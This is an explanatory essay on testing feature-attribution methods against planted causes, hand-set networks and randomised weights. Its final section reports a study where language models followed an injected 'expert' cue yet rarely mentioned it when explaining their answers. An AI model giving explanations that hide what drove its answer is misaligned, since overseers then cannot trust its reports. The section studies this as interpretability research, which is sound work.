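In a network with four inputs and three hidden units, we can work out by hand which unit changed the answer. We can't do this in larger networks, so researchers sometimes build a known dependence into the data or the network. They then know what an attribution method should find before they run it, without relying on another attribution method. But they still have to make sure that the model uses the dependence they built in.

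### Changing the data so that a model must use a known feature

Suppose a cancer centre stamps its X-rays with a small watermark and a general hospital doesn't. The centre's images contain more cancers, so a model may learn to look for the watermark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the model may instead ignore the watermark and rely on medical signs. They found the same problem in an earlier dataset by Adebayo and others, in which dogs and birds always have different backgrounds. A model trained on it could classify images from either the background or the animal alone, so a correct attribution need not highlight only the background.

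Zhou and colleagues therefore make the original features less predictive of the label before adding a new feature. With two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the watermark according to the new label. The expected accuracy of a model that ignores the watermark is at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the original image contains no information about the new label, so only the watermark can explain an accuracy well above 50%. With 200 test images, a model that ignored the watermark would have a 0.3% chance of getting at least 60% right and practically no chance of getting 95% right.

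They trained 100 image classifiers on pairs of similar bird species. Each classifier had to detect one of five changes: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. Accuracy exceeded 95% in 70% of the runs. For these models, they measured the share of the total absolute attribution score that fell within the region where the change could occur. They included images without the change because a model can also use the absence of the change.

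A faithful method should place nearly 100% of the score in the region, while randomly spread scores would place about the same percentage there as the region's share of the image. None of the five methods tested came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

For a watermark, 100% is a reasonable target. For a brightness change, that target may be too strict, because a network could detect the change by comparing the region with its surroundings. The surroundings would then act as a suppressor variable, and a faithful method should give the surroundings some of the score.

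Zhou and colleagues also varied $r$. At $r = 0.8$, a perfect classifier can get at most 80% accuracy from the original features alone, and the Shapley values for accuracy give the planted feature at least 70% of the credit. As $r$ rose, SHAP's scores fell as expected for watermarks but not for the other changes. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because these Shapley values divide accuracy over a dataset, while SHAP divides a single output.

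In another experiment, they gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A BiLSTM with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their share of the attention averaged 10.3% over 11 training runs.

Each of a BiLSTM's vectors includes information from neighbouring words, so the network may have obtained an article's information from the vector at an adjacent position. The experiment is therefore evidence against treating the weights as scores for words, but not against treating them as scores for vectors.

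### Cutting connections and setting weights by hand

In 2022, Rao, Böhle and Schiele's *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* made some inputs unable to affect the output, so that attribution methods could be tested without knowing what the network had learned. The inputs were four photographs arranged in a 2 × 2 grid. In an earlier version of this test, a method did well if it placed the score for a class on the photograph of that class. But the network processed the whole grid, so features of a dog in one corner could raise the output for a different breed in another. The test might therefore have penalised a method that was right to highlight both dogs.

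Rao and colleagues passed each of the four photographs through the network separately and gave each one its own classifier. The other three photographs then cannot affect that classifier's output, so any score they receive is wrong. The researchers also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight whatever looks like the class.

Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, had this problem. It adds up the feature maps of a late layer, each weighted by its average gradient over all positions. Suppose a map's gradient is 4 in the connected photograph and 0 in the other three. The average is 1, and Grad-CAM applies this weight everywhere, including to the disconnected photograph of the same class.

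Gradient times input and integrated gradients did almost perfectly, but they could hardly have failed, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected input is exactly zero. Even a method that multiplied gradients by random numbers would pass. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show whether a method distributes scores correctly within the connected photograph.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, went further and set a network's weights by hand, after showing why designing the data isn't enough. A network trained on images with relevant objects both at the edge and in the centre reached 100% accuracy using only those at the edge, so a benchmark that required high scores in the centre would have penalised a faithful method.

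Their main hand-built network finds the most common foreground colour in an image by detecting a set of colours and counting their pixels. To detect whether a colour channel has the value $N$, it computes

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\bigr), \qquad I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}$ is 1 if $x$ exceeds $i$ and 0 otherwise. With $N = 127$, an input of 127 exceeds 126 but not 127, so the detector outputs 1. It outputs 0 for 128, which exceeds both, and for 126, which exceeds neither. Another unit combines the red, green and blue detectors and responds only if all three match. Every pixel of a foreground colour therefore matters equally, and background pixels don't matter.

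Zhang and colleagues used F1 to compare the scores with this known answer and counted 0.5 as a pass. The result often depended on the settings.

| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | With the true background colour as baseline | With a black baseline |
| Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time | With the true background colour as replacement | With a black replacement |
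| LIME | With regions from the segmentation model SAM | With regions from an older algorithm |
| Deep-SHAP | If signs don't count | If positive or negative scores must match separately |

When the baseline is the true background colour, integrated gradients gives every background pixel a score of zero, so its success is partly automatic. Few analysts of ordinary photographs have a baseline that identifies the irrelevant pixels in advance.

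Zhang and colleagues also used their network to check three common intervention tests. Insertion adds pixels in order of score, deletion removes them in that order, and Sensitivity-N compares summed scores with the measured drop in the output. They ranked attribution methods by each test and by F1, then built a second version of the network that responds erratically to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each measure's ranking and the correct ranking.

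| Measure | Normal network | Network that responds erratically to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three correlations fall, though they are imprecise because they cover only a few methods. This supports the concern that unfamiliar replacement values can distort an intervention test. We can measure the distortion here because the right answer is known.

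### Whether the results carry over to ordinary models

Zhang and colleagues call a method model-agnostically faithful if its faithfulness stays above a threshold for every network in a class. Failing on one network is enough to show that a method lacks this property, but they don't treat a pass as proof that it has the property, because the other networks in the class remain untested.

A method's failure on a built model is also evidence, though less conclusive, that it will be unreliable on trained networks. Planted causes are usually simple and strong, so we have little reason to trust a method that misses them to find weak or entangled ones. The evidence is weaker if the failure comes from something peculiar to the built model. For example, colour detectors that respond to exactly one whole number are flat almost everywhere, and a method that fails on them may do better on smoother functions.

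The built model should be as similar as possible to the one an analyst wants to explain, so that an attribution method's success on the first carries over to the second. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first use their own kind of data to train models that are guaranteed to rely on certain known features, then check whether the planned attribution method finds those features. A dry run can test only for artefacts that developers think to plant.

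A method may also highlight a planted feature for the wrong reason. *Feature salience* (2026) trained image classifiers on three kinds of data, in which a watermark was associated with the class, unrelated to it, or absent. All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark when it was overlaid on test images, for all three kinds of model. If only the models trained with a class-associated watermark had been tested, this result would have looked like success.

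This shows that a test with a planted cause also needs a control model that lacks the cause. It doesn't prove that the maps are wrong, because a classifier that never saw a watermark in training may still react to one. Removing the watermark and measuring the change in each classifier's output would settle whether it does.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds a watermark to a growing share of the training images for a classifier of zebras and horses. As the share rose beyond 25%, the watermark's average rank among 12 image segments improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while its effect on accuracy rose from 3.6% to 50%, at which point the model relied entirely on the watermark. The ranks were useful for detecting the shortcut early but measured its strength poorly, because a feature near the top of a ranking has little room to rise.

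Recent benchmarks have only partly adopted these lessons. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs its datasets with explicitly defined models, so evaluators do not have to guess what a model learned in training. It derives the correct scores relative to a baseline, so a method that uses a different baseline may score lower because it measures something different. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) bases the correct scores on intervention.

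*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds and assumes that a trained network's decision regions match the shapes. The same kind of assumption failed in Zhang and colleagues' example. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) has a similar weakness because it takes the correct scores from the function that generated the labels, while the scores being tested explain a trained network. For its non-linear datasets, it also calculates the correct scores with the gradient-times-input formula, which favours related methods, including its own.

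Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol in which Bastings and colleagues insert certain words into text as shortcuts. The researchers add the missing step of verifying that the trained model uses these words before they check whether attribution methods rank them near the top.

### Randomising the weights

A control can also destroy what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared each attribution map with the map the same method produced for a network with random weights. For the linear function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights produce a new map. A map that stays the same when the weights are randomized can't show what the network learned.

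"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output. In a separate test, it trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, then compared their saliency maps with those of networks trained on the real labels.

Gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. Leavitt and Morcos note that edges also stand out to people, so such maps look right whether or not they reflect the network.

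Here, rank correlation compares one method's maps of a trained and a random network, rather than the maps of two methods. A high correlation counts against the method, but a low one is barely evidence in its favour, because a method that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the absolute scores still correlated strongly with the original ones after several layers had been randomised, but the correlation for signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately. The bird in a photograph was still recognisable on a heat map of absolute scores.

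### Why some propagation rules barely register later layers

In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that most methods that propagate scores backwards by modified rules also fail the randomisation test. They traced this to rules that pass back only positive relevance, which means each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Over many layers, the product of these matrices tends towards rank one, as in rollout, and returns the same pattern, up to scale, for any starting relevance.

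For example, let every layer multiply by

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the relevance starts as (1, 0) to explain "cat" and as (0, 1) to explain "dog". The table shows how it propagates backwards through the network.

| Layers passed | Explaining "cat" | Explaining "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.76, 0.24 | 0.72, 0.28 |
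| 3 | 0.752, 0.248 | 0.744, 0.256 |

After three layers, the two explanations are almost the same, so the last layer, which distinguishes the classes, has almost no influence on the map. Sixt and colleagues show this in the image classifier VGG-16, where one such rule produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

Negative entries can prevent this. With

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

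the columns still add up to 1, so the rule conserves relevance. But two layers turn (1, 0) into (5, −4) and (0, 1) into (−4, 5), which makes the explanations more different. The basic rule of relevance propagation allows negative relevance and doesn't converge in this way.

Of the modified propagation methods that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT passed. They attributed this to the way its positive and negative scores influence each other. They predicted from their theory that separating the two would make DeepLIFT converge as well, and it did.

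### When similar maps are not a fault

The randomisation test assumes that a faithful map would change when the network is randomised. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), by Binder and others, challenges the test. According to *Playing the network backward*, the paper argues that randomising a network from the top preserves structure from the input and the scale of the activations, which can keep the similarity between the maps before and after randomisation misleadingly high.

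Suppose the last layer has two inputs, a unit for the object with an activation of 10 and a unit for the background with an activation of 0.1. If their weights change from 3 and 2 to random values of 0.5 and 4, their contributions (activation times weight) change from 30 and 0.2 to 5 and 0.4. Setting the object unit to zero would still change the output more than setting the background unit to zero. If both random weights come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the object has the larger effect in 99.4% of cases. A faithful method should therefore usually rank the absolute scores in the same order for the random network as for the original.

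The signs differ because a random weight is negative half the time. This could explain why Adebayo and colleagues found that the absolute scores of some methods stayed similar while the signed scores changed. An analyst can measure intervention effects in both networks to tell whether a map that stays similar is faithful or insensitive. Similar maps count against a method only if the effects have changed.

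The objection doesn't apply to every method that fails. Sixt and colleagues' maps for the cat and the spaniel both came from the trained network, so random weights can't explain why they match. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that maps of this kind show which input information the network uses in its decision, and do not score the inputs. That may be a fair description, but it means the maps aren't attribution scores. A map that is the same for both classes also can't show which pixels favour one over the other.

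Another difficulty is that the result can depend on the similarity measure. The scores 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, although their rank correlation is −1. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which presents a vision transformer that produces its own explanations, reports that the map after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original. But the rank correlation across image patches was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 10.9%, about what chance would give.

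In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the measures disagree in the other direction. After randomising the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16, the maps from the SplitLRP method still had a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look, was only 0.45 to 0.56. The paper acknowledges Binder's criticism and keeps the test as one diagnostic among several. *Playing the network backward* also keeps the test but leaves out SSIM.

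*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a neural weather model, extends the test. It compares the trained model's maps with those of five randomised copies, and compares both with the raw input. If the trained model's map resembles the input as closely as a random model's does, the similarity between the two maps may come from the input alone.

### An injected cause with matched controls

A random network differs from a trained one in many ways, so outperforming it doesn't show that a result depends on the particular variable an analyst has in mind. In *What Would Falsify It?* (September 2026), Eftekharizadeh argues for a control that matches the original test as closely as possible except for the identity of that variable.

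Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, adding the sentence raised the rate at which three language models gave that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain the answer, the models rarely mentioned the expert. The experiments tested whether the computation behind the explanation nevertheless used the expert's opinion.

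Eftekharizadeh examined three kinds of evidence that researchers often accept for such a claim. Each looked promising until a suitable control was applied.

| Evidence | Promising result | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry the effect. | On one set of questions, the top components had 2.42 times the effect of random ones. | On an independent set, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2. |
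| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation. | The output measure moved by 0.194. | Activations from a run in which the expert chose another option moved it by 0.189. |
| A direction in the activations encodes which option the expert chose. | In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing it had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction of similar geometry. | A direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. |

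The last row shows why the type of control matters. The direction predicted the expert's choice with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be perfect), and an analyst who used only the random direction as a control would have reported a success. The scrambled direction came from the same fitting procedure and made edits of similar size, but it carried no information about the expert's choice. Even the original effect was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's opinion in the prompt.

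To prevent a search for favourable results, Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into 202 for developing the methods, 298 for settling the remaining choices and 1,616 for the final test. Eftekharizadeh also fixed the controls and thresholds for the final method before reading the test results, and the software blocked repeats of completed runs. The separate test questions mattered for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the 298 questions, with a margin of error that excluded zero, but on the test questions the effect was −0.0006 and could not be distinguished from zero.

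The first three models failed the final test. Llama-3.2-1B passed for one of two interventions, which replaced the value along the direction instead of erasing it. But these edits were roughly 3 and 12 times larger than those of the two controls, which could explain the larger effect. Changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion, so the effect might reflect agreement instead of the choice itself. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass with both alternative explanations and leaves the criterion unchanged.

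The evidence still shows that the expert's opinion changes the answer and that the expert's choice can be read from the model's activations. It does not show whether the explanation uses this information. If a control fails, the tested intervention has not established that use, but the information might still reach the explanation by another route.

The injected sentence is a known cause of the answer but not of the explanation. Eftekharizadeh used a different cue as a positive control and showed that the first kind of analysis could locate a strong effect on the answer. A stronger check would use a model built so that its explanations have to depend on the expert's opinion. If the same interventions missed that dependence, their failure to find it in ordinary models would be weak evidence that it is absent there.
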